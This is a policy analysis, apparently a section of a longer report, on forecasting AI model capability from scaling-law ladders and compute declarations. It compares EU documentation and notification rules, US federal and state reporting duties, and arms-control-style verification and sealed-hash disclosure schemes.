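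| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Bits per byte | Coding pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.9 billion | 18 billion | 10²⁰ | 0.820 | 5% |
| Medium | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 10²¹ | 0.740 | 12% |
| Large | 9.1 billion | 183 billion | 10²² | 0.688 | 23% |
| Final (forecast) | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 10²⁵ | 0.618 | 60% |

The loss falls by 0.080 with the first tenfold increase in compute and by 0.052 with the next, which is 65% as much. If the loss follows a power law with a floor, each further tenfold increase lowers it by 65% as much as the one before. The next three would therefore lower the loss by 0.034, 0.022 and 0.014, bringing it to 0.618.

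The pass rates are simpler to extend because OpenAI's second law has no floor. Their negative logarithms are 3.00, 2.12 and 1.47, each about 70% of the one before. Three more steps at that ratio give 0.50, which corresponds to a pass rate of 60%. If the large model had scored 21.5% instead of 23%, the forecast would be about 57%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* does include a floor, and if some of the problems are faulty, 60% is too high.

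The loss forecast is very sensitive to small measurement errors. A curve with three constants passes exactly through three points, so the fit leaves no residuals from which to estimate its error. If the medium model's loss were 0.738 or 0.742 instead of 0.740, the forecast would be 0.628 or 0.607. On the original curve, those losses correspond to about 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an error of 0.3% either way in one small model's loss produces a hundredfold range in effective compute.

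Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the floor. If the assessor already knew the floor for this text, an error of 0.002 in any one of the three losses would move the forecast by little more than 0.001. This is a strong argument for an agreed text, because an assessor could pool many developers' ladders to estimate its floor. The estimate would be approximate, since the fitted floor may depend partly on the training data. More models would also reduce the uncertainty. Marin's suite has several model sizes at each level of compute and repeats some of the larger runs with different random seeds, which shows how much the loss varies by chance.

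Large developers already build ladders for their own use. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes one with eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters, in which the number of layers determines nearly all of a model's other dimensions. To judge a change in the recipe, the company trains several sizes with and without the change and calculates how much more compute the old recipe would need to reach the same loss.

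However, such a ladder may not match how the final model was trained. Microsoft AI tested most changes to the architecture at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but trained its final model at about 865 in the main stage of pretraining. The model then trained on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code. Gadre and colleagues found that overtraining raises the whole loss curve, so an assessor who extrapolated from a ladder with the lower ratio would predict too low a loss for the final model's compute. The developer should train the declared ladder at the final model's ratio and state which training stages the ladder covers.

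The declaration should also include batch size. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison predict loss from model size, batch size and the number of weight updates. Their formula did better than the one by Hoffmann and colleagues when extrapolated to as much as a thousand times more compute.

Microsoft AI also warns that the benefit of a new method or dataset often shrinks as compute grows. The largest model in a ladder should therefore be as close to the final model in training compute as the developer's budget allows. The invented ladder uses only 0.1% as much compute as the final run, and adding a model with 10²³ FLOP would raise that to 1.1%.

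### Weakening the small models

A developer that wants its final model to look weak could deliberately train the smaller models badly, and doing this to the largest of them would have the most effect. If the large model in the example had a loss of 0.698 instead of 0.688, the forecast for the final model would rise from 0.618 to 0.658, which is the loss the original curve predicts for a model trained with only 7 × 10²² FLOP. Wasting about 40% of the large model's compute would cause this small increase in its loss, and a badly chosen learning rate could do the same. Training the medium model badly would instead make the final model look stronger, because loss would seem to fall faster as compute grows.

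Comparing the forecast with the final model's loss reveals the trick. If the forecast was 0.658 and the model reaches 0.618, the forecast was off by 6%, far more than Marin's forecasts were. But this check is possible only after training, and an assessor without access to the model must also trust the developer's figure for the final loss.

An assessor can look for a kink in the curve before then. In the spoiled ladder, the second improvement in loss is 53% of the first, rather than 65%. With three models, that difference could pass as the result of an unusual recipe, but with five or six it would stand out. A careful developer would spoil every model by a different amount to keep the curve smooth.

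The remaining option is to compare the declared models with public ones. Anyone can download the Delphi models and measure them on the agreed text, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) provides losses and test results for 485 published models. If a leading company's small models do worse than Marin's with equal compute, the company should explain why. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) proposes a neural network that learns from public training runs, including those of Marin and OLMo, to predict performance from a full list of training settings. An assessor could use such a network to estimate how well each declared model should have performed, provided its settings resemble those of the public runs.

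The strongest check is to train one of the small models again. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP takes about three days on one H100, and a run of 10²² FLOP takes about three days on a hundred. Whoever does this needs the developer's data and code, which would also be valuable to a competitor.

Small models can also go wrong by accident, so a poor result does not prove cheating. Dial reports that in one Marin test at 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, raising a single learning rate by 20% made the largest spike in update size about ten times worse, although the original setting had looked fine.

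A developer could also mislead an assessor without spoiling anything, by declaring an older ladder. Microsoft AI adds each successful change to its baseline and builds the next ladder on that, so a company working this way has several genuine ladders, and the older ones are weaker. The declaration should therefore date the ladder and list every difference between its recipe and the final one. Ideally, the developer would declare the ladder it used when it decided to start the final run, with training logs from before that date. It needed that ladder to be accurate because it was about to commit a great deal of compute based on it.

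## What the European documentation form and American reporting rules ask for

The European *Model Documentation Form* is probably the fullest compute declaration that a regulator can currently request, but it has no field for smaller models or for training loss. The form belongs to the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The *Transparency Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to have the information ready when they place a model on the European market. They must update it when the model changes and keep old versions until ten years after release. A company that doesn't sign must still provide the information listed in the Act's Annex XI, but the annex doesn't specify how precise any figure must be.

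The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that providers of genuinely open models may be exempt unless those models present systemic risk. An assessor can download and test them anyway.

### The fields of the form

The table lists the fields that bear on capability and the precision the form requires in information for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

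| Field | What the provider enters |
| --- | --- |
| Total parameters | A number with at least two significant figures |
| Amount of data | The number of data points for training, testing and validation, to two significant figures, and the unit |
| Training time | Wall-clock days and days of use for each type of chip, to one significant figure, and the period measured |
| Training compute | Total operations, to two significant figures, and the method of measurement |
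| Inference compute | FLOP for a task that the provider chooses, to two significant figures |
| Dependencies | Names and versions of models already on the market that the provider modified or fine-tuned |
| Authenticity | A hash of the weights or the address of the service, where available |
| Architecture | A general description of about 20 words, and about 100 more on the design |
| Training process | The main stages, techniques and design choices, in about 400 words |
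| Data | Check boxes for type and origin, and descriptions of selection, content and processing in 200 to 300 words each |

Two significant figures keep the rounding error to about 5%, which is more than accurate enough for a prediction. One significant figure for chip-days is a poorer choice. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, or 1.285 million chip-days, which the form would let Meta enter as 1 million. An assessor using the declared compute would then calculate a utilisation of 44% instead of 35%. A large discrepancy, like the 14% utilisation of the smallest Llama model, would still be visible, but the rounding could hide a moderate one.

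The form's sample answers show what this check can catch. They list 400,000 days on A100 chips and 200,000 on H100s, enough for 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak 16-bit speed. The sample answer for training compute is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would require 86% utilisation, above the usual range of 20% to 60%. The samples illustrate separate fields and don't describe one model, but in a real declaration these numbers would be a good reason to question the provider.

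### What the numbers give in combination

The form has no field for active parameters or for epochs, but an assessor can sometimes work them out. Dividing the declared compute by six times the total parameters P and the training data D gives

r = C / (6PD)

For a dense model that reads its data once, r is about 1. In a mixture of experts, r falls to the share of parameters that are active. If the developer trains on the data several times and enters the size of the dataset, r rises to the average number of epochs. When both happen, r is the active share multiplied by the epochs. Here is the ratio for three models from earlier sections, assuming that DeepSeek read its data once:

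| Model | Total parameters | Data entered | Compute | r | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 670 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.055 | One parameter in 18 is active |
| phi-4 | 14 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ | 3.0 | Three epochs on average, but almost 14 for one source |
| Model G | 2.6 billion | 61 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10²³ | 158 | 164 epochs |

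The ratio can't separate the two causes when both are present. A mixture-of-experts model with one parameter in 18 active, trained for 18 epochs, has an r of 1, the same as a dense model trained on fresh text.

The field for inference compute can resolve this. The form's sample task is generating 100,000 tokens. At two operations per active parameter for each token, DeepSeek would enter 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for V3. An assessor could divide that by 200,000 to get 37 billion active parameters, then use the training compute to calculate the number of epochs. The field may be one of the most useful on the form for predicting capability, though it seems to be there mainly because of energy use.

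This calculation depends on how the provider filled in the fields. If the provider estimated inference compute from chip time at peak speed, but the chips ran at 10% utilisation, the model would look ten times too large. "The size of the training data" could mean either the distinct tokens or all the tokens processed. If Model G's provider entered 10 trillion, r would be 1, as if no data had been repeated.

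The compute total may also include more than pretraining. The invented developer's run came to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's counting rules, but only 8 × 10²⁴ of that was pretraining, so the ratio would be almost 40% too high if the data field covered pretraining alone. Asking directly for active parameters and epochs would be much safer than inferring them this way.

### What the form leaves out

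The form's most damaging omission is compute by training stage. Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, DeepSeek could update V3's form for R1 instead of starting a new one. The compute entry would rise from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.4 × 10²⁴ at most, and might not change at all, although R1 is far better than V3 at competition mathematics. The form requires a description of the training stages, which should at least mention reinforcement learning but needn't include any numbers.

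Epochs appear only in the sample text for that description. The sample model makes a single pass over its pretraining data and ten passes over a set of human preferences. A provider that followed the sample closely would disclose its epochs, but it could instead write 400 words about its optimiser and leave them out.

The form has no field for the number format used in training, which an assessor needs to check the compute against the chip-days. A careful description of the measurement method would mention the format.

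The form has a check box for synthetic data, which covers only private data created by or for the provider. A provider would tick it for phi-4, whose training text was more than half synthetic, and also for a model with 1% synthetic text. The provider should also describe the models and methods that generated the data, so Microsoft could have named GPT-4o there. Providers aren't asked for the amount of such data or for the teacher model's loss or scores.

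The dependencies field goes back only one generation, so Cursor would list Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2 but wouldn't have to mention Kimi K2. The field covers only models already on the market, which excludes an unreleased base model. It also doesn't cover a teacher model, because training on a teacher's output doesn't modify the teacher. The hash, if there is one, identifies only the declared model.

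The form also has no place for benchmark scores. An assessor could use it to estimate effective compute, but would have no results from the declared model or any smaller one to check the estimate against.

The AI Office can try to fill these gaps by requesting more information. Signatories commit to provide any additional information the Office needs for its tasks, if the Office states a legal basis and purpose. This helps an assessor who already knows which detail is missing.

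### The notification at 10²⁵ FLOP

A provider must also send the Commission a separate, much shorter declaration when its model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or when it is reasonably foreseeable that the model will. Since providers allocate chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they must keep tracking compute, including after release, in case later training takes the model over the threshold.

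The notification must contain the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider made the estimate. The rules allow an error of 30%, so the second figure often means little. This tolerance does almost no harm to prediction. On the slopes for the Llama families, 30% more compute corresponds to at most about 5% of the capability gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The tolerance makes a real difference only for models near the threshold.

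The assessor gets very little information besides the compute figure. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the estimate for Composer 2.5 is 3.9 × 10²⁵. Notifications for the two would contain almost the same number, although one is a dense general-purpose model from 2024 and the other is a programming agent from 2026 with 32 billion active parameters.

### Contesting the classification

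A notification is far more informative when the provider argues that its model shouldn't count as a systemic-risk model. The Act presumes that any model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, but the provider can try to rebut this with evidence.

The Commission wants the provider to include the benchmark results it has achieved or forecast, for example from a scaling analysis. It also strongly advises adding the architecture, number of parameters and training examples, data curation, training techniques, modalities, expected tool use and expected context length. An assessor with this information could make a decent prediction. But only providers who claim that their model is weak have any reason to send it, since a company that accepts the classification need only submit the compute estimate.

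Those providers also benefit from a low forecast, which gives them a motive to train their small models badly. The Commission is partly protected because the provider bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument and the information later proves misleading or substantially incomplete, it can reverse the decision.

The Commission judges high-impact capabilities by comparing the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, not against a fixed level. The assessor therefore needs to know how good the leading models are, as well as the model's forecast score. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, which is a reasonable first guide but would be misleading for a model with an unusual training recipe. It won't accept the argument that safeguards make a highly capable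 model safe, so the dispute is only about capability.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a comparison of American and European definitions, notes that the criteria for this include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset and benchmark performance. The Act's criteria therefore include the inputs that matter for prediction, but providers don't have to send them with the notification.

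### Evaluation results for systemic-risk models

Once a model has systemic-risk status, Section 2 of Annex XI requires its provider to go beyond inputs and describe in detail how it evaluated the model, including the results, criteria and metrics. Where applicable, the provider must also describe adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and adaptations such as fine-tuning.

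The Code implements this mainly through its Safety and Security chapter. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed records of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for the AI Office. The chapter also requires a report on each systemic-risk model around the time of release. The report describes the model's capabilities, how the company trained it and how it differs from the company's other models. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples let a reader see whether a low score came from a lack of ability or a badly run test.

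These documents contain much of the information that a compute declaration leaves out. They provide measurements instead of predictions, at least for the abilities tested and the tools and answer lengths used. But the results arrive when the model is finished, and until then the Commission may have only the estimate in the notification.

### Europe in late 2026

All these duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in force. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request documentation, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines.

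The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions and that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

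Mondaq doesn't list training compute among its subjects. The Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers fall short, so it may come to rely on compute mostly to decide which models to examine. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office still prefers technical discussions with companies and intends to use its formal powers when discussions fail. Companies could disclose details in these discussions that no form requires, but outsiders wouldn't know which ones.

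There is more pressure to change the compute threshold than the form. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note from February that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and ranked further criteria for systemic risk lower. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The threshold appears to have stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP through the autumn.

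Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would remove the notification duty for models like the largest Llama 3.1 and Composer 2.5. The Commission would receive fewer declarations, and they would be no more informative than before. The delayed criteria might have helped more, since the Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators to the threshold. Until the Commission does so, compute is the only measure that triggers a notification for a newly trained model.

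The guidelines have probably not changed either. The Star reported on them on 18 July 2025 in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, which is further evidence that Mayer Brown's 2026 dates are mistakes.

### The American federal duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set the first American reporting requirement based on training compute. It applied to companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one. The order defined such models partly by capabilities such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, and directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

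That wording covered "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by training with whole numbers. The AI Act's threshold mentions only floating-point operations. The lower limit for biological data reflected the fact that the subject of the data affects what a given amount of compute can produce. A general-purpose model with some biology in its training text would still have been subject to the higher limit.

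In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would have told the department whether it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. The same requirement would have covered computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough connections between their machines. The department would then have sent the company a survey to answer within 30 days.

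The surveys would have covered four subjects: training activities and how the company protected them, who held the model's weights and how the holders secured them, the results of adversarial testing, and any other information about the model's safety or about risks to national security. The proposal did not list parameters, tokens or compute by stage as separate items. The department could have asked about them under the first or last subject, so an assessor's ability to predict capability would have depended on which questions the department chose.

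The cluster report had no equivalent in the European form. A cluster at the reporting limit would contain about 100,000 H100 chips, based on their speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so the government would have had warning of the next model as well as the current one.

None of this became a permanent rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

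### California and New York

California came close to a better definition in 2024. A version of its bill SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model whose compute was large enough that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10²⁶-operation model from 2024. This amounted to a threshold on effective compute. It would have covered a model that reached that performance with less compute by using a more efficient recipe, but developers would have had to predict their model's performance themselves, which is difficult, and defend the prediction.

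Later versions of the bill, which the governor vetoed, replaced that test with a minimum training cost of $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the first test widens coverage to include capable models trained with less compute, while the second narrows it by dropping models that have become cheap to train.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. This definition is sensible for capability prediction because it includes compute inherited from earlier models. But the law uses the figure only to decide which developers have duties, and doesn't require them to report it.

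Developers must publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months. An assessor could learn something about dangerous capabilities from these summaries, if they are specific enough, but couldn't calculate anything from them.

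New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a minimum compute cost of $100 million. To address a weakness of compute thresholds, the bill also covered a student model distilled from such a model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. The reports it requires cover safety plans and incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California.

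### What an assessor could predict under each

The table compares the main regimes by the information they require. "If contesting" means that the Commission wants or strongly advises a provider to include the item when disputing its classification.

| | European form | European notification | European evaluation documents | Commerce proposal (2024) | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
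| When | From release, on request | Before or during training | Around release | Each quarter | At release |
| Training compute | Total | Total | Not the main subject | Whether above 10²⁶ | Whether above 10²⁶ |
| Parameters | Total | If contesting | Within the architecture description | Not listed | No |
| Amount of data | Yes | If contesting | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Active parameters, epochs | Sometimes recoverable | No | Not listed | Not listed | No |
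| Compute by stage, number format | No | No | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Earlier models | Immediate base | No | Differences from own models | Not listed | No |
| Loss or smaller models | No | Forecasts, if contesting | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Test results | No | If contesting | Yes | Adversarial tests | Summaries, from large companies |

The uncontested European notification supports only a crude prediction. For the Commission's own Model C, that prediction would overstate effective compute by a factor of about eighty. Leading developers rarely train flagship models that unevenly, so the usual error from this source should be smaller, but readers still can't tell from the number alone when a developer has done something unusual.

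The form is much better. With total parameters, tokens and compute, an assessor can estimate the pretraining loss of a dense model and can often do the same for a mixture of experts. Judging by the DataComp-LM experiments and Apple's, the choice of data would still leave effective compute uncertain by a factor of two to five, and the assessor would largely have to guess the effect of reinforcement learning. For a model like R1, that guess would matter more than everything on the form.

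The only information SB 53 provides for predicting capability from training inputs is that a covered model passed 10²⁶ operations. Its risk summaries could still be more useful than an exact compute total to someone worried about a particular danger. The European evaluation documents are more useful still, because they contain detailed results.

The high thresholds leave a large gap. Training phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 took less than 10²⁵ FLOP each, so none of them would have triggered a notification in Europe or a report under the American rules for general-purpose models. Anyone can test these three because their weights are public. If a company trained a closed model as efficiently, the AI Office could request its documentation form after release, but the company would not have to provide benchmark results unless the Office asked for them or designated the model.

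## How much detail can be given without revealing the training recipe

The data mixture, the reinforcement learning compute and the results of smaller models would greatly improve a prediction, but they are also what a competitor would most like to see. OpenAI left most details of GPT-4's training out of its technical report because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". These are separate concerns, since the recipe could help a rival win customers or help a reckless developer build something dangerous. OpenAI objected more to publishing the details than to sharing them, as it also planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

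Some companies consider even the compute total sensitive. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, warns that training compute "could be highly sensitive information". It also proposes that providers update the European documentation form only for substantially modified models, partly because frequent updates could expose sensitive data. Under that proposal, DeepSeek would probably not have had to update V3's form for R1.

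*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the scoring, since 55 indicators were new and others had become stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026), which still treats this edition as current, advises caution for the same reason. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed a training total of 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and no total in 2025.

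Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies, on average, 26% of the points for disclosing compute and 15% for disclosing the properties of their data. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final training run, and the developers of the models that probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see compute as a competitive advantage and deliberately keep it secret.

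IBM earned every available point for data, compute and cost. It put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter model at about $10 million, of which only $2 million went to the final pretraining run. A company at the frontier has more to lose, so IBM's example doesn't show whether others could be as open without losing too much.

### What each field gives away

| Field | Value to the assessor | Value to a competitor |
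| --- | --- | --- |
| Total and active parameters | High: without them, effective compute was wrong by a factor of 80 for Model C | Low to moderate: reveals roughly what the model costs to run |
| Tokens and epochs by source | High when text repeats: Model G's tokens were worth about a tenth of their number | Moderate: shows which sources are worth repeating |
| Filtering method | Low, unless the assessor can test it | Very high: a competitor could copy it |
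| Score of a small model trained on the same data | High: reduces a two- to fivefold uncertainty | Low to moderate: shows that the data is good, but not why |
| Teacher model and share of synthetic text | High for a model like phi-4 | Moderate to high: a competitor may be able to use the same teacher |
| Reinforcement learning tokens by domain | High for a reasoning model | Moderate: shows where the developer invested |
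| Reinforcement learning problems and scoring programs | Moderate | Very high: these are the training material itself |
| Reference ladder, results only | High | Moderate: reveals how efficient the recipe is |
| Reference ladder with all training settings | Slightly higher | Very high: close to a full recipe |
| Chip-hours and number format | Low, except as a check on other fields | Low to moderate: reveals the cost of training |
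| Test results at a stated inference budget | Very high for the abilities tested | Low: most companies publish some already |

The middle column is based mostly on the experiments in earlier sections. The last column is largely guesswork, because nobody seems to have measured how much time or compute a competitor saves by learning one of these facts. The entry on filtering has the best support, because anyone who knows how the DataComp-LM filter works can build a similar one.

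The conflict is limited because an assessor mostly needs to know how well a recipe works, while a competitor needs to know how to carry it out. For example, the results of a reference ladder don't reveal the learning rates or the data filter. They do show a competitor that a more efficient recipe exists, which might lead it to search harder, though how useful that would be is again a guess.

A developer could reveal still less by declaring only a forecast of its model's scores. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register performance predictions across various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. A forecast reveals almost nothing about the recipe, but an assessor can't check it without the smaller models' results.

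Delaying disclosure also makes it less harmful to the developer. Training recipes improve so fast that a competitor gains much less from a two-year-old recipe than from a new one. Details published after two years would come too late to predict the capabilities of the model they describe, but they would let assessors fit better scaling laws for later models.

### Europe's graded precision

The European *Model Documentation Form* handles the conflict by giving different readers different levels of precision:

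| | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
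| Inference compute | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

Downstream companies, which build products on the model, receive their version without asking. The AI Office must request its information, and national authorities must go through the Office. Each request may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets. It also lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the Union that have signed an agreement to protect it adequately.

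The largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, shows how rounding affects a prediction. The next table applies the refitted loss formula to every combination of values that the rounded entries allow. In the table, an order of magnitude of 10²⁵ means anything from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | AI Office's version | National authority's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
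| Parameters | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | 100 to 500 billion |
| Tokens | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Predicted loss | 1.892 to 1.893 | 1.884 to 1.920 |
| Range of effective compute | 8% from lowest to highest | 6 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Rounding increases the uncertainty from 8% to a factor of more than ten. Based on the slopes for the Llama families, that factor corresponds to between a quarter and almost half of the capability gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The national version can therefore separate a very large model from a small one, but it can't rank two large ones.

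The rounding is also easy to undo. National authorities receive the inference compute to two significant figures. If the task is to generate a stated number of tokens, that is enough to calculate this model's parameter count. Knowing the parameter count narrows the range of effective compute from more than tenfold to about 1.5-fold. The training energy would also narrow the estimate of training compute, though less precisely. This helps the authority predict capability, but a regulator that wants to hide a number has to round every field from which a reader can calculate it.

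### Rival states

The European arrangement depends on companies trusting the AI Office, or at least having to obey it. Two rival states have no such office in common. Each would worry that the other might copy its training recipe, and neither could sue over a leak.

The New START arms-control treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026, dealt with a similar problem by requiring each side to disclose the numbers of its weapons but not their designs. Twice a year, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their types and locations and a unique identifier for each weapon. Inspectors could visit a missile base, choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host could keep the warheads under covers that hid their design. The data exchanges also depended on both sides' willingness to continue, and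 they stopped after Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

New START inspectors could count covered warheads because the treaty counted each warhead on a missile as one, whatever its design. A treaty that counted FLOP in the same way would not predict capability, because capability depends on the training details that a state would want to hide.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match, because it applies to commercial factories that also have trade secrets. States declare the factories to an international organisation in The Hague. For some widely used chemicals, they report a plant's yearly production only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, which is as coarse as the compute figure for Europe's national authorities. Under the convention's confidentiality annex, the organisation must request only the information it needs, classify it by sensitivity and show it only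 to staff who need it. Staff sign secrecy agreements, and a commission handles disputes over leaks. During some inspections, the host may cover equipment and remove sensitive papers.

Wide ranges do little harm under the convention, because the organisation can send inspectors to resolve its doubts. An assessor who has no access to the model must base the whole prediction on the declaration, so ranges that suit a chemical plant may be too wide for a training run.

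### What proposed AI agreements would have states declare

Most proposals focus more on proving that a state has obeyed a limit than on predicting capability. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) comes closer than most to what an assessor needs. It lists what an inspector could learn about a training run: the total compute, whether the data includes material such as code for cyberattacks, the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning, and the model's benchmark scores, including after fine-tuning on a task. An agreement could combine these, for instance by capping the performance of any model trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code. But Shavit concedes that scaling laws could not yet reliably predict what a model would be able to do.

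In one proposed design, each AI chip occasionally saves the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of it. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data, settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors check a random sample of chips. For every hash they find, the developer must produce a record of a run that would have led to it. The developer could send the chips to a neutral site to keep inspectors out of its data centre.

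Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. This assumes ten million chips worldwide, each about three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate doesn't cover chips inspectors don't know about, or older ones without the necessary security features.

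*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and others, 2024) deals mainly with detecting violations through satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, inspections and built-in chip features. These methods can reveal an undeclared data centre but very little about a training recipe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses pretraining compute as a stand-in for danger. It says rules based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, would be better, but that the science is too immature to support them.

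The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare runs above 10²² FLOP in advance, with the training code and an estimate of total compute. DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded the ban threshold and phi-4 would have fallen just below it, so even under such a low cap, an assessor would need to know about the data and the teacher model.

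*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls for by far the most detailed declarations, covering the weights, training data, training code and information on hardware utilisation. States would report all of this through technology designed to let them prove compliance without exposing the contents. Declaring who owns the chips is less sensitive than declaring what the chips do, so cautious rivals could start with ownership, though ownership data alone can only be used to predict how much a state could train.

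### Sealed declarations

A state or company can use a hash to commit to a detail without revealing it. It writes the exact data mixture in a file, publishes the file's hash and keeps the file private. If the other side later challenges the declaration, the declarer opens the file, and anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that it hasn't been changed.

Short entries need extra protection. Only 360 parameter counts between 1 billion and 10 trillion have two significant figures, so a rival could hash all 360 and see which one matched. The declarer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and revealing that number only when opening the entry. Hashing every field separately lets the declarer answer a challenge about epochs without opening the reinforcement learning data.

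A hash doesn't help with prediction until someone opens the file, and it doesn't show that the contents were true. An assessor would still need at least a range for each field. The hash could then discourage the declarer from giving a false range, provided the agreement specifies who may demand to see the file and what happens if the declarer refuses.

### A neutral body that makes the prediction

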